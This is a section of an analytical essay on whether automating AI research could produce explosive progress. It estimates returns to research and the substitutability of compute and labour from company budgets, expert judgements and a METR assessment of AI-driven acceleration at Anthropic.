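### Returns to research at OpenAI

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied this method to OpenAI in a 2025 article for Epoch AI, using data from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They stated growth rates in natural logarithms, so a rate of 1.1 a year means tripling each year.

| | Yearly growth rate | Equivalent multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1.3 | 3.7 times |
| Staff | 0.85 | 2.3 times |
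| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.1 | 3.0 times |

The analysis used 0.67 as compute's share of the budget, the midpoint between two estimates. The first, 0.59, comes from OpenAI's 2024 spending of $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries. The second, about 0.75, counts only research staff and includes equity pay and a broader set of research costs.

Research effort then grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15 a year, and the returns to research were 1.1/1.15, or about 0.96. Each doubling of effort produced slightly less than one doubling of efficiency.

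That figure applies to a company whose compute and staff both grow. If AI systems multiply the labour while research compute stays fixed, each doubling of labour adds a third of a doubling to effort, and the effective return falls to about 0.32. Under Cobb-Douglas the shares never change, so the return stays at that level, far below the threshold of 1 for an explosion. The return would be 0.40 at a compute share of 0.59 and 0.23 at a share of 0.75.

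Ho and Whitfill also counted published papers instead of staff and compute. This gave central estimates of the returns above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with wide uncertainty on both sides of 1. But dividing these estimates by three to allow for fixed compute put them all below 1 as well.

The budget share of two thirds is close to that of the few other companies that have published accounts. Epoch AI took figures from the filings of MiniMax and Z.ai, which both went public in January 2026. MiniMax spent $142 million on development compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, so compute's share was 75 per cent. Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half of that year, which makes compute's share 72 per cent. Excluding final training runs, at the proportions Denain and Wu estimated, lowers both shares to about 70 per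 cent. The staff figures include people who do no research, so compute's true share is probably somewhat higher at both companies.

Anthropic's 2025 figures are less helpful. Before the company published its accounts, Epoch AI used press reports of $4.1 billion for development compute and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else except inference, which would put compute's share at 59 per cent or more. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that the prospectus shows an operating loss of $8.06 billion on revenue of $4.59 billion, so total costs were about $3 billion higher than Epoch AI had assumed. If the extra $3 billion all went on staff and other non-compute costs, the lower bound falls to 41 per cent.

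### A second estimate and its inputs

Cunningham and colleagues repeated the exercise in September 2026 and got a return of exactly 1, which they used in their threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. They put the annual growth rate of efficiency, staff and experimental compute at ln 3 each, which means each triples every year. Because staff and compute grow at the same rate, the result does not depend on their budget shares, for which they had no good data.

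The result is exactly 1 only because of rounding. Their sources put staff growth at 2 to 3 times a year, and for compute they used the growth of the world's stock of AI chips, about 3.3 times a year. Combining that figure with Ho and Whitfill's staff growth and budget share gives 1.02. The two exercises also share an author and an assumed rate of efficiency growth, so their agreement is only a weak check.

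Efficiency growth is the least certain number in the calculation. The table uses Ho and Whitfill's inputs but replaces their efficiency growth rate with the other rates that Cunningham and colleagues list.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | With research compute fixed (Cobb-Douglas) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small scale) | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, largest scale) | 0.80 | 0.27 |
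| 3 times | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 3.5 times (all algorithms) | 1.1 | 0.36 |
| 10 times (all algorithms) | 2.0 | 0.67 |

The evidence cannot show whether returns are above or below 1 when compute is growing. If compute were fixed and the budget share were two thirds, efficiency would have to grow about 30-fold a year for returns to reach 1, which is far above any of these estimates.

Errors in headcount matter less here than in the regressions, since labour has a weight of only a third. If OpenAI's staff grew 1.7 times a year, as press reports suggest, the returns rise from 0.96 to 1.05. The compute figure matters more. Ho and Whitfill took it from OpenAI's annual spending, apparently without adjusting for falling chip prices. If the price of an operation fell by a quarter each year, the quantity of compute grew at about 1.6 instead of 1.3, and the returns fall to 0.82. Cunningham and colleagues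 suggest deflating total research spending by an index of input prices, but no suitable index exists yet.

Counting research done outside the company would instead raise the estimate. OpenAI builds on ideas from universities and other companies, but the inputs leave out the people who produced them. Ho and Whitfill expected that staff and compute had grown more slowly in universities. If so, total research effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's own, and the returns were higher. If half of the relevant effort came from outside and grew half as fast, the returns would be about 1.3, or 0.4 with compute fixed. However, Ho and Whitfill noted that outside ideas may be less useful because many do not work at the scale of the largest models.

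Anthropic's prospectus allows a more recent calculation. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, up from at least $1.20 billion a year earlier. That is about a fivefold increase, or 1.6 in natural logarithms. If staff grew 2.4-fold and compute again had a share of two thirds, research effort grew about 3.9-fold. For the returns to reach 1, algorithmic efficiency must have grown by the same factor. Nobody has a good estimate of efficiency growth for that year, and the compute total includes final training runs.

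Research effort also includes work done by AI systems, which was a negligible input in OpenAI's data for 2022 to 2025. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's 100-fold rise in the share of research compute used for coding inference implies much faster growth in research effort now. How much inference adds depends on its share of the budget, which was tiny for most of that period. If inference rose from 0.1 to 10 per cent of research spending in six months, its daily contributions would add up to only about 0.1 in logarithms, or about 10 per cent more effort. The same rate of growth would add much more if it started from a 10 per cent share.

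### Steady growth and cheaper experiments

The formula g_A/g_F is exact only if the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is constant. If that rate was rising, the true returns were higher than the formula gives. For example, if efficiency growth sped up by 10 per cent a year and φ were 0.4, the returns would be about 1.1 instead of 0.96. Ho and Whitfill suspected that the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, might have been such an acceleration, but they had only an average growth rate.

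The ratio also doesn't determine λ and φ separately. Returns of 0.96 are consistent with φ = 0.4 and λ = 0.57, or with φ = 0.8 and λ = 0.19. With compute fixed, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort 4.6-fold under Cobb-Douglas. The pace of progress would immediately rise 2.4-fold if λ = 0.57, but only 1.3-fold if λ = 0.19. Automation could therefore produce quite different initial speedups at two companies with the same measured returns.

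Davidson's argument that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need may not remove the penalty for fixed compute, because it also implies that effective research compute grew faster in the past. At OpenAI, effective research compute would have grown by 1.3 + 1.1, or 2.4 a year, and research effort by about 1.9, which lowers the measured returns to 0.58.

This is higher than 0.32 but still below 1, and efficiency would still have to grow 30-fold a year to reach the threshold. The required growth is the same because compute accounts for two thirds of past progress in both calculations, whether it is measured as chips alone or as chips multiplied by better algorithms. Even with experiments that need less compute, these data do not point to an explosion.

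### Why the share does not reveal σ

An input's budget share measures the effect of a small increase in that input from its present level. How the share changes after a large increase depends on σ, which cannot be estimated from one year's accounts.

Labour's share here means its weight in research effort, which would equal its budget share if the company could freely adjust both inputs. With the CES function, multiplying labour by 100 while compute stays fixed multiplies the ratio of labour's share to compute's share by 100^ρ. If labour's share starts at one third, the ratio starts at one half. At σ = 0.83, ρ is −0.2 and 100^ρ is 0.40, so the ratio falls to 0.20 and labour's share falls to about one sixth.

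| σ | Labour's share after a hundredfold increase | Research effort | Ceiling on effort | Share × returns of 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.005 |
| 0.83 | 17% | 3.1 | 7.6 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 33% | 4.6 | none | 0.32 |
| 2 | 83% | 16 | none | 0.80 |

All four rows start at 0.32 because they use the same budget, so an analyst who saw only OpenAI's 2024 accounts could not tell them apart. Only the Cobb-Douglas row stays at 0.32. If compute and labour are substitutes, the effective return approaches 0.96 as labour grows. That is just below the threshold, so slightly faster efficiency growth would be enough for an explosion.

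Compute's present budget share does supply the weight γ in the CES function, which discussions of σ usually assume. The two are equal if K and L are measured relative to their present levels. Forethought calculated that with ρ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold, which corresponds to equal weights. If compute is two thirds of the budget, the ceiling on research effort at the same σ is 7.6 times its present level. The ceiling is 14 times if the share is 0.59 and 4.2 times if it is 0.75. A modest correction to the accounts therefore moves the ceiling about as much as a sizeable change in σ.

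### Do AI companies minimise costs?

The method so far and both of Whitfill and Wu's regressions assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of compute and labour. A commenter on their forum post doubted this, guessing that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18. These guesses imply elasticities of 0.58 for labour and 0.24 for compute, a ratio of about 2.5.

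A cost-minimising company would then spend 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The commenter put the actual ratio at about 0.28, roughly a ninth of that. The commenter framed the problem in terms of Cobb-Douglas and was unsure whether it carried over to CES. It does, because at minimum cost the ratio of spending equals the ratio of elasticities for any smooth production function.

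Whitfill replied that the best available data were OpenAI's 2024 spending of $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, a ratio of 0.7. Using that ratio cuts the gap from nine to about 3.6, though it compares a guess about Anthropic with OpenAI's accounts. Both dollar figures are open to revision, which could change the gap.

| Labour cost | Compute cost | Labour ÷ compute | Gap from 2.5 |
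|---|---|---|---|
| $0.7 billion (salaries) | $1 billion | 0.7 | 3.6 times |
| $1.75 billion (with equity pay) | $1 billion | 1.75 | 1.4 times |
| $1.75 billion (with equity pay) | $4.5 billion | 0.39 | 6.4 times |

The second row uses Whitfill and Wu's assumption that salary is 40 per cent of total pay, which nearly closes the gap. The third row also replaces the reported research compute with Epoch AI's later estimate of all development compute except final runs, which brings back most of the gap. Ho and Whitfill's adjusted compute share of 0.75 likewise implies a gap of 7.5. Whitfill's reply therefore answers less of the objection than it seemed to.

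The objection still depends on the commenter's guesses, for which the comment gave no evidence. If they are right, labour's weight in the growth accounting would be about 0.71 instead of a third. Returns to research would be 1.1, or 0.8 with compute fixed. Under Cobb-Douglas, efficiency would need to grow only about fourfold a year for an explosion, instead of 30-fold, and some published estimates of efficiency growth are higher than fourfold.

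Cunningham and colleagues accept that companies may not minimise costs perfectly, but argue that budget shares still reveal what companies believe about the value of each input. This is reasonable if companies can freely buy either input at the price in their accounts. The more serious problem is that companies decide what to buy by comparing marginal costs, and the last researcher hired or chip bought may cost much more, or much less, than the average recorded in the accounts.

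### Hiring and equity pay

Hiring costs could explain part of the gap. New researchers need training and supervision from experienced ones, who then have less time for their own work, and the commenter suggested that this burden had grown since 2021 as OpenAI and Anthropic expanded. Competition for staff also makes each additional researcher more expensive. If a company has to raise everyone's pay by 5 per cent to attract 10 per cent more researchers, each additional researcher costs about 1.5 times the average. To account for a gap of 3.6 on their own, hiring costs would have to raise the cost of the last researcher to 3.6 times the payroll cost. That is a large increase, although it may be plausible for a company that doubles in size every year.

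Equity is a larger problem for the accounts themselves. Anthropic's stock-based pay rose to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026 from $286 million a year earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. That figure excludes restricted stock units, which are shares that employees receive only after a period of service and a public listing. If Anthropic had listed on 30 June, it would have recorded another $2.9 billion for these units immediately and $23.7 billion over later years.

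If labour costs were only the recorded $2.2 billion, compute's share of research spending in that half-year would be about 73 per cent. Adding the unrecorded $2.9 billion lowers it to 54 per cent. These percentages are only illustrative, because they leave out cash salaries, cover all employees and assign the whole $2.9 billion to one half-year, although some of it belongs to earlier periods. But they show that the timing of one accounting charge can matter more than the entire range of compute shares that Ho and Whitfill considered.

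The value of shares on the day they are granted is a better guide than their later value to what a company thought it was paying for a researcher. Shares granted in 2017 had a modest value at the time, even if the employee later became rich. A later rise in the share price is not always a labour cost, though the company may need to make new grants to keep staff who can now afford to leave.

### The price of a chip used for research

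The marginal cost of compute can differ from its average cost. With a bulk discount, the last chips a large buyer rents are cheaper than the rest, so spending overstates how much research the company expects from a little more compute. This would help explain the commenter's gap. Whitfill wanted data on how Nvidia discounts large orders, and such data would also help correct the regressions.

For Anthropic in 2026, the difference probably ran the other way, with the last chip costing more than average. Tom's Hardware reports that the company buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and rents short-term compute at a higher price per unit when demand exceeds that capacity. Sacra, a research firm that covers private technology companies, estimates that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter.

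Chips used for research also have an opportunity cost. Anthropic runs all its compute as one pool, and customers want more than it can supply. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.38 billion serving customers and took in $16.29 billion, or nearly $7 per dollar of serving cost. If it could have sold more capacity at close to that rate, an hour of research compute cost it far more in lost revenue than in rent. By that measure, it must have valued its experiments highly to run so many, which is hard to reconcile with the guess that compute adds little. But the $7 is an average, and selling much more capacity might have required lower prices.

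Some compute spending has purposes other than current research. The commenter suggested that companies might be buying chips to earn revenue or to have them ready for when AI systems can do research. If so, the spending reflects what companies expect from compute later, and compute's share of the current budget overstates its current value to research. Orders placed more than a year ahead also cause the share to overstate that value when growth falls short of expectations, and to understate it when growth exceeds them.

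Compute spending is also harder to interpret because some suppliers own part of the buyer. Daily Sabah reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and Google has committed up to $40 billion, while Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google. A supplier that is also a shareholder might pay a high price for its stake in return for a large compute contract. The compute rent would then include part of the buyer's cost of raising money, and nobody outside the two companies could tell how much.

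A compute share of two thirds may still be right for large AI companies. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia, told R&D World that compute costs his team far more than its employees do. Nvidia makes its own chips, so its internal price for them may differ from what others pay, but its managers face much the same choice between spending on compute and spending on staff.

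### The same gap in the regressions

If companies do not minimise costs, this affects the two uses of headcount differently. The growth accounting depends on the size of the gap between marginal and average costs. If compute's true weight were 0.29 instead of 0.67, the estimated returns with compute fixed would be wrong by a factor of 2.5, even if the gap had stayed constant.

A gap between recorded pay and the true cost of labour biases the regressions only if it grows over time. Suppose hiring costs rose over the decade until the last researcher hired cost 3.5 times recorded pay, while recorded pay rose 20-fold relative to the price of compute. The true relative price of labour then rose 70-fold, and the same growth in compute per employee would imply a σ of 1.8 in the raw-compute version, not 2.58. Compute and labour would still be substitutes, but companies would have replaced researchers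 with chips less readily than the recorded prices suggest.

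## Expert judgement, borrowed estimates and experiments

Before Whitfill and Wu fitted their regressions, the debate about compute bottlenecks relied on an estimate from US manufacturing. Oberfield and Raval (2014) had estimated σ between labour and capital there at 0.7, and Epoch AI used that figure as a guide to AI research. Researchers' judgements are a second kind of evidence. A third has appeared since AI systems began to do a noticeable share of the work, because their help changes the supply of labour far faster than hiring can.

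### An elasticity from factories

Oberfield and Raval built their figure up from data on individual plants. It combines two responses to a rise in wages: each plant uses more machinery per worker, and production shifts towards plants that already use a lot of machinery. An AI company with plenty of labour and few chips can respond in two similar ways, by running fewer experiments in each project and by shifting effort to projects that need few experiments.

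In AI research, a σ of 0.7 would cap the gain from unlimited labour at about fivefold with equal weights, and at 2.6-fold with compute weighted at two thirds, as in OpenAI's budget. Davidson, writing for Forethought, had heard that economists' estimates of ρ for the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, or σ between 0.45 and 0.87. With equal weights, the cap across that range runs from just under twofold to about 100-fold.

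Such estimates often come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. Over that range, σ has little effect on output. With equal weights, doubling labour raises output by 41 per cent at σ = 1 and by 33 per cent at σ = 0.5. Automation could raise labour a hundredfold or more. The two values give very different outputs at that scale, and Davidson calls an extrapolation of that size heroic.

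Most of the estimates also measure what happens within a year or so, and studies of longer periods tend to find higher values. The economist Chad Jones suggested in 2003 that this is because firms cannot at first make good use of an influx of workers, but later invent production methods that suit the new mix, so the economy looks roughly Cobb-Douglas in the long run. Davidson argues that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise AI research in days or weeks. This assumes that reorganising mostly requires thinking. If a company has to run experiments to learn which small tests predict results at full size, compute will also limit how fast it can reorganise.

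Extra thinking also achieves less in a factory than in AI research. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment, and designing every step better would save it much less. Like Whitfill and Wu's model, the manufacturing estimates also leave out the quality of labour. The figure of 0.7 is therefore a reasonable first guess without other information, but almost any direct evidence about AI research should replace it.

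### Judging the ceiling directly

Davidson also works backwards from the maximum speed-up, meaning how much faster a company's algorithms could improve if it had an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers but only today's chips. After talking to AI researchers, Davidson finds a limit below 10 times implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. The superintelligent workforce could generate better ideas, optimise all the software that a model runs on, design more informative experiments, and stop each one as soon as its result was clear.

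With equal weights, a ceiling of 10 corresponds to a ρ of −0.3 and a ceiling of about 30 to a ρ of −0.2. Davidson therefore thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, or σ between 0.83 and 1. But the ρ implied by a ceiling depends on the weights. If compute is weighted by a budget share of two thirds, a ceiling of 10 implies a ρ of −0.18 and a ceiling of 30 a ρ of −0.12. Anyone who accepts both Davidson's ceilings and that budget share should put σ even closer to 1 than he does.

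A small survey supports the same conclusion. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI progress would be if every researcher were as good as the company's best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. At a ρ of −0.4, Epoch AI's rounded version of the manufacturing estimate, the CES formula with equal weights limits the speed-up from labour to slightly below six times. A company staffed entirely by its best people would then already progress as fast as any superintelligence could make it. If the eight guesses are roughly right, a ρ of −0.4 is hard to believe. But the best researchers also choose better experiments and so get more from each chip, which the CES formula does not account for.

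Davidson says the exact value of ρ between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude, but with equal weights the formula gives about a threefold difference after three. Multiplying labour by ten raises effort 3.2-fold at ρ = 0 and 2.8-fold at ρ = −0.2, while multiplying it by a thousand raises effort 32-fold and 10-fold respectively.

Davidson also argues that AI can improve by several routes, which need different amounts of compute. If a company runs short of chips for experiments on new architectures, it might instead work on scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and check its own work. It would choose whichever route made the best use of plentiful labour. This is a good reason to expect σ to be higher for the company as a whole than for any one kind of experiment, but a weaker reason to expect no ceiling, because the routes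 that need little compute may run out of improvements first.

### Eight orders of magnitude of compute

A commenter on Davidson's note objected that past growth in compute and labour already provided a test of the CES formula over an enormous range. The compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, while the number of people working on leading AI systems had grown by only three or four. The commenter argued that if compute and labour were strong complements, one of them should have been a hard limit on progress at the start or end of that period.

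If compute per researcher has risen by 4.5 orders of magnitude since 2012 and compute now has a weight of two thirds, then at ρ = −0.4 labour's weight in 2012 would have been less than 1 per cent. Doubling the number of researchers would then have raised research effort by only about half a per cent. At ρ = −0.2, labour's weight would have been about 6 per cent. A weight below 1 per cent is not believable for a period in which a few people with two graphics cards changed the field, and 6 per cent is doubtful. The rising share of research budgets spent on compute is also evidence against compute and labour being strong complements.

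Davidson found the objection compelling when the formula uses raw compute, and took it as further reason to think ρ was above −0.2. He thought it much weaker when the input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, because that number had changed little and perhaps fallen slightly. He guessed that cognitive labour had grown a hundredfold over a decade, but only about tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and a decline in researchers' average quality. With the number of experiments constant and ρ at −0.4, tenfold growth in labour would have lowered its weight from 56 per cent to a third. Compute would have become more of a bottleneck, but researchers would still have been useful, which roughly matches what the companies report.

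The historical record therefore rules out strong complementarity between labour and raw compute, but leaves open strong complementarity between labour and frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu's two regressions also give different results for raw compute and frontier experiments. The commenter, Davidson and the regressions all draw on the same decade of growth, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

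The commenter also pointed out that a ceiling depends on the starting point. If one slow researcher had all of today's chips, the formula with equal weights and a ρ of −0.4 would imply that unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up this person's progress no more than sixfold, which is absurd. Davidson replied that equal weights would be wrong in that case. The company would pay almost nothing for more chips, since its only researcher could not use those it had. Real companies pay a great deal for both chips and researchers, so neither input can be close to worthless at the margin.

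### A company of slow thinkers

The same commenter imagined a company with OpenAI's resources, staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly than people and the best of whom is only about as good a researcher as OpenAI's median technical employee. The commenter guessed that this company would progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. By symmetry, a company whose staff thought ten times faster than people and were all as good as OpenAI's best should progress perhaps ten times faster, since it would be a strange coincidence if extra thinking stopped helping at exactly the level of OpenAI's present staff.

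The CES formula is symmetrical only at σ = 1, so the argument from symmetry needs care. The table shows the effect of a tenfold change in labour, with compute held fixed and given a weight of two thirds.

| σ | Slowdown with a tenth of the labour | Speed-up with ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.71 | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.83 | 2.4 times | 1.9 times |
| 1 | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
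| 2 | 1.7 times | 3.0 times |

A company whose research would slow down more with slower staff would also gain less from faster staff. A tenfold cut in labour causes a tenfold slowdown only at σ = 0, where faster staff would bring no gain. The aliens are less able as well as slower, so their labour is worth less than a tenth of a human team's, and the slowdown could be larger at any σ. Even so, a large slowdown does not by itself imply that a large speed-up is possible.

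Davidson took the remaining point, about coincidence, seriously. He said a defender of the frontier-experiment version can reply that the aliens would have more chips than they could write code for, and would never ask for more. Human researchers constantly ask for more compute, which suggests that labour is not the only limit for them. It would still be a coincidence that labour helps up to the present level and not much beyond it, but the demand for compute confirms that coincidence. Davidson doubted that more compute would be useless to the aliens. They could search automatically over many architectures, or run every experiment at full size, and evolution produced intelligence with no researchers. He thought the point about coincidence was probably the strongest argument against the frontier-experiment version, though not a decisive one.

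Time can also limit research, even when chips and labour are plentiful. Some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones, and adding people does not shorten a training run. Davidson accepted that this slows progress to some extent. Ho and Whitfill make the same point about models of automated research, which let progress rise without limit as soon as the number of researchers does. A measured ceiling on the speed of research could therefore come from waiting instead of a low σ, in which case adding chips would not raise it much.

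### Guesses from inside the companies

People who run experiments at leading companies have some idea of how much more compute would help. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who thought the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". This implies an elasticity of research speed with respect to compute of log 5 / log 10, or about 0.7, which is close to compute's share of OpenAI's research budget but far above the 0.24 implied by the forum commenter whose guesses about Anthropic left a ninefold gap in spending.

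The guess provides little information about σ. With compute weighted at two thirds, ten times the compute raises research effort 4.6-fold at σ = 1 and 4.1-fold at σ = 0.83, and a guess of "maybe five" is too rough to distinguish between them. The researcher may also have been thinking of larger final training runs, not only more experiments.

Inference Magazine concludes from this and similar remarks that AI companies are short of compute for experiments, not researchers. It argues that every chip running an AI researcher is unavailable for experiments, so a company should run no AI researchers until their ideas are better than those of its best people. This conclusion is too strong. If the elasticity is 0.7 for compute, it is 0.3 for labour under constant returns. Moving 1 per cent of research compute to AI researchers then increases research output if it adds more than about 2.3 per cent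 to the company's labour, even if the AI researchers' ideas are no better than anyone else's. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute going to coding inference suggests that the company has judged such a trade worthwhile.

Newer surveys of staff ask mostly about AI tools, so they can measure the growth of labour but not its substitutability with compute. It can also be unclear what a claimed gain means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* usefully defines a fourfold gain as one that would leave Anthropic indifferent between having its present AI systems and having no AI help but staff who do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The article describes a gain of that size as very unlikely.

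Staff may report how much faster AI lets them finish their current tasks. These include extra tasks they took on precisely because AI does them quickly, which inflates the reported gain. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and about the value of the work to the respondent's team or managers. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey gave little evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because earlier work had shown that people judge such gains badly.

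A July note by METR (2026) tried to estimate a researcher's total output from code output, using Cobb-Douglas and CES functions with two inputs, code and everything else that a researcher does. A large increase in code can mean only a modest increase in labour if the elasticity of substitution between these inputs is low. For example, if code accounts for a quarter of a researcher's output and AI multiplies code by 45, as Anthropic reported for its engineers, the researcher becomes 2.6 times as productive under Cobb-Douglas, but only 1.3 times as productive if the elasticity is 0.5.

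### AI assistance as a natural experiment

AI assistance comes closer to testing σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, than anything in the years covered by Whitfill and Wu's data. It can multiply a company's cognitive labour within months, while the company's chip supply grows on a schedule set a year or more earlier. If research speeds up almost as much as labour grows, labour must be able to substitute for compute.

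In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks. METR saw scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, and spending on AI agents over time, and interviewed about 15 members of staff. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November, and thezvi quotes the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

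METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI but stressed that this share was very uncertain. The acceleration surprised many specialists. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

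Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model gave a much larger figure for their own work. In interviews and informal Slack polls, they estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, notes that this was double the figure from a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

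The two numbers would fit together if compute were a partial bottleneck. Suppose labour really did rise 12-fold, research compute was the same as it would have been without AI, labour's weight was one third, and research sped up in proportion to research effort. A doubling of the pace then requires

[2/3 + (1/3) × 12^ρ]^(1/ρ) = 2

The solution is ρ of about −0.2, or σ of 0.83, which is at the edge of Davidson's preferred range. At that value, a further doubling of labour would add about 17 per cent to research effort.

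This result is only illustrative, since small changes in either number produce large changes in σ. The table gives the σ implied by other combinations.

| Growth in labour | Pace × 1.3 | Pace × 1.8 | Pace × 2 | Pace × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.45 | 2.2 | perfect substitutes | impossible |
| 8 times | 0.41 | 0.81 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 12 times | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 1.6 |

If AI caused 80 per cent of the doubling, it raised the pace 1.8-fold. With 12 times the labour, that gives a σ of 0.71, almost the same as in manufacturing. If the true gain in labour was 8-fold, a doubling implies Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1). If it was 4-fold, a doubling implies that compute and labour are perfect substitutes, which is absurd and would suggest that one of the other inputs to the calculation is wrong.

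Two features of the evidence point to a higher σ. The polls describe the newest model in October 2026, whereas the measured acceleration of 1.9 times is an average over a year in which AI helped less. The capabilities index also rises with training compute, not only with better algorithms. If growing training runs supplied half of the old pace of improvement and still supply the same amount, a doubling of the total pace means that the part due to better algorithms tripled. With 12 times the labour, that tripling implies a σ of about 1.6.

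Faster growth in research compute would instead mean that σ is lower than the table implies. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but its published conclusion does not rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute for research, training and internal use rose about fivefold in a year. If this was faster than before, part of the acceleration came from added compute. Infobae reports that the index could also overstate progress, because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check and because the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

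METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments, or any other bottleneck, would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This finding would count against a very low σ, but METR had little confidence in it and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times. Outsiders cannot examine the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell by how much.

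### Experiments on compute and labour

Ho and Whitfill argue that analysts have extracted most of what they can from existing data and would now learn more from experiments. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each researcher improves algorithms. Random allocation would remove the endogeneity that weakens the regressions.

An experiment to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution, would need to give teams very different compute budgets. With compute weighted at two thirds, doubling a team's compute raises its output by 59 per cent at σ = 1 and by 50 per cent at σ = 0.5, a gap that ordinary variation between teams would hide. Cutting compute is cheaper and more informative than increasing it. A team with its usual staff and a hundredth of its usual compute has the same ratio of labour to compute as a company that has multiplied its labour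 by 100 without adding compute. The team's output would fall to 16 per cent of normal at σ = 2, 4.6 per cent at σ = 1, 3.1 per cent at σ = 0.83 and 1.5 per cent at σ = 0.5.

Measuring that output is the hard part. Most advances in algorithms are small and a few are very large, so the experiment might need dozens of teams working for many months. Teams with few chips would also learn from the findings of teams with more, which would make compute look less necessary than it is. A short trial could have the opposite effect, because teams with few chips would need time to adopt methods that use less compute. Someone would also have to test each team's ideas at the size of the largest models, which only a few companies can afford.

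A company could instead hold the experiment budget fixed and vary labour. This would be easier with AI systems as the researchers, because a company can add many copies in an afternoon, while assigning people to teams at random is slow and unpopular. One team might get enough inference compute to run ten AI researchers and another enough to run a thousand, with the same number of chips for experiments. Copies of one model tend to have similar ideas, so the result would mix the effects of scarce experiment compute and duplicated work. To separate the two, the company would also need teams whose experiment budget grew along with their AI workforce.

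No company appears to have published a trial that randomised compute in this way. Ho and Whitfill also suggested testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and Gundlach and colleagues did so at modest scale when they compared the Transformer with the LSTM. The nearest thing to a randomised trial of research inputs is METR's study of software developers, in which METR randomised access to AI, rather than compute, for each task. The study became harder to run as the tools improved. METR (2026) reported that some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent ran. Researchers assigned a hundredth of their normal compute might well be less likely to finish their tasks too.

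Researchers could ask research managers, at almost no cost, how much faster their group would progress with twice the compute, with twice the staff, and with twice of both. The inputs are complements if the gain from doubling both exceeds the product of the separate gains, a test that does not depend on prices or on cost minimisation. If σ is 0.5, with the weights used above and constant returns, twice the compute multiplies output by 1.5 and twice the staff by 1.2. Doubling both doubles output, which is more than the product of the separate gains, 1.8. If σ is 2, the separate gains are 1.63 and 1.30, and their product, 2.1, is more than the gain from doubling both. No manager can judge progress that finely, so it would be better to ask about a hundredfold increase in labour, although nobody has managed a group that has had one.

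## How forecasts use the elasticity

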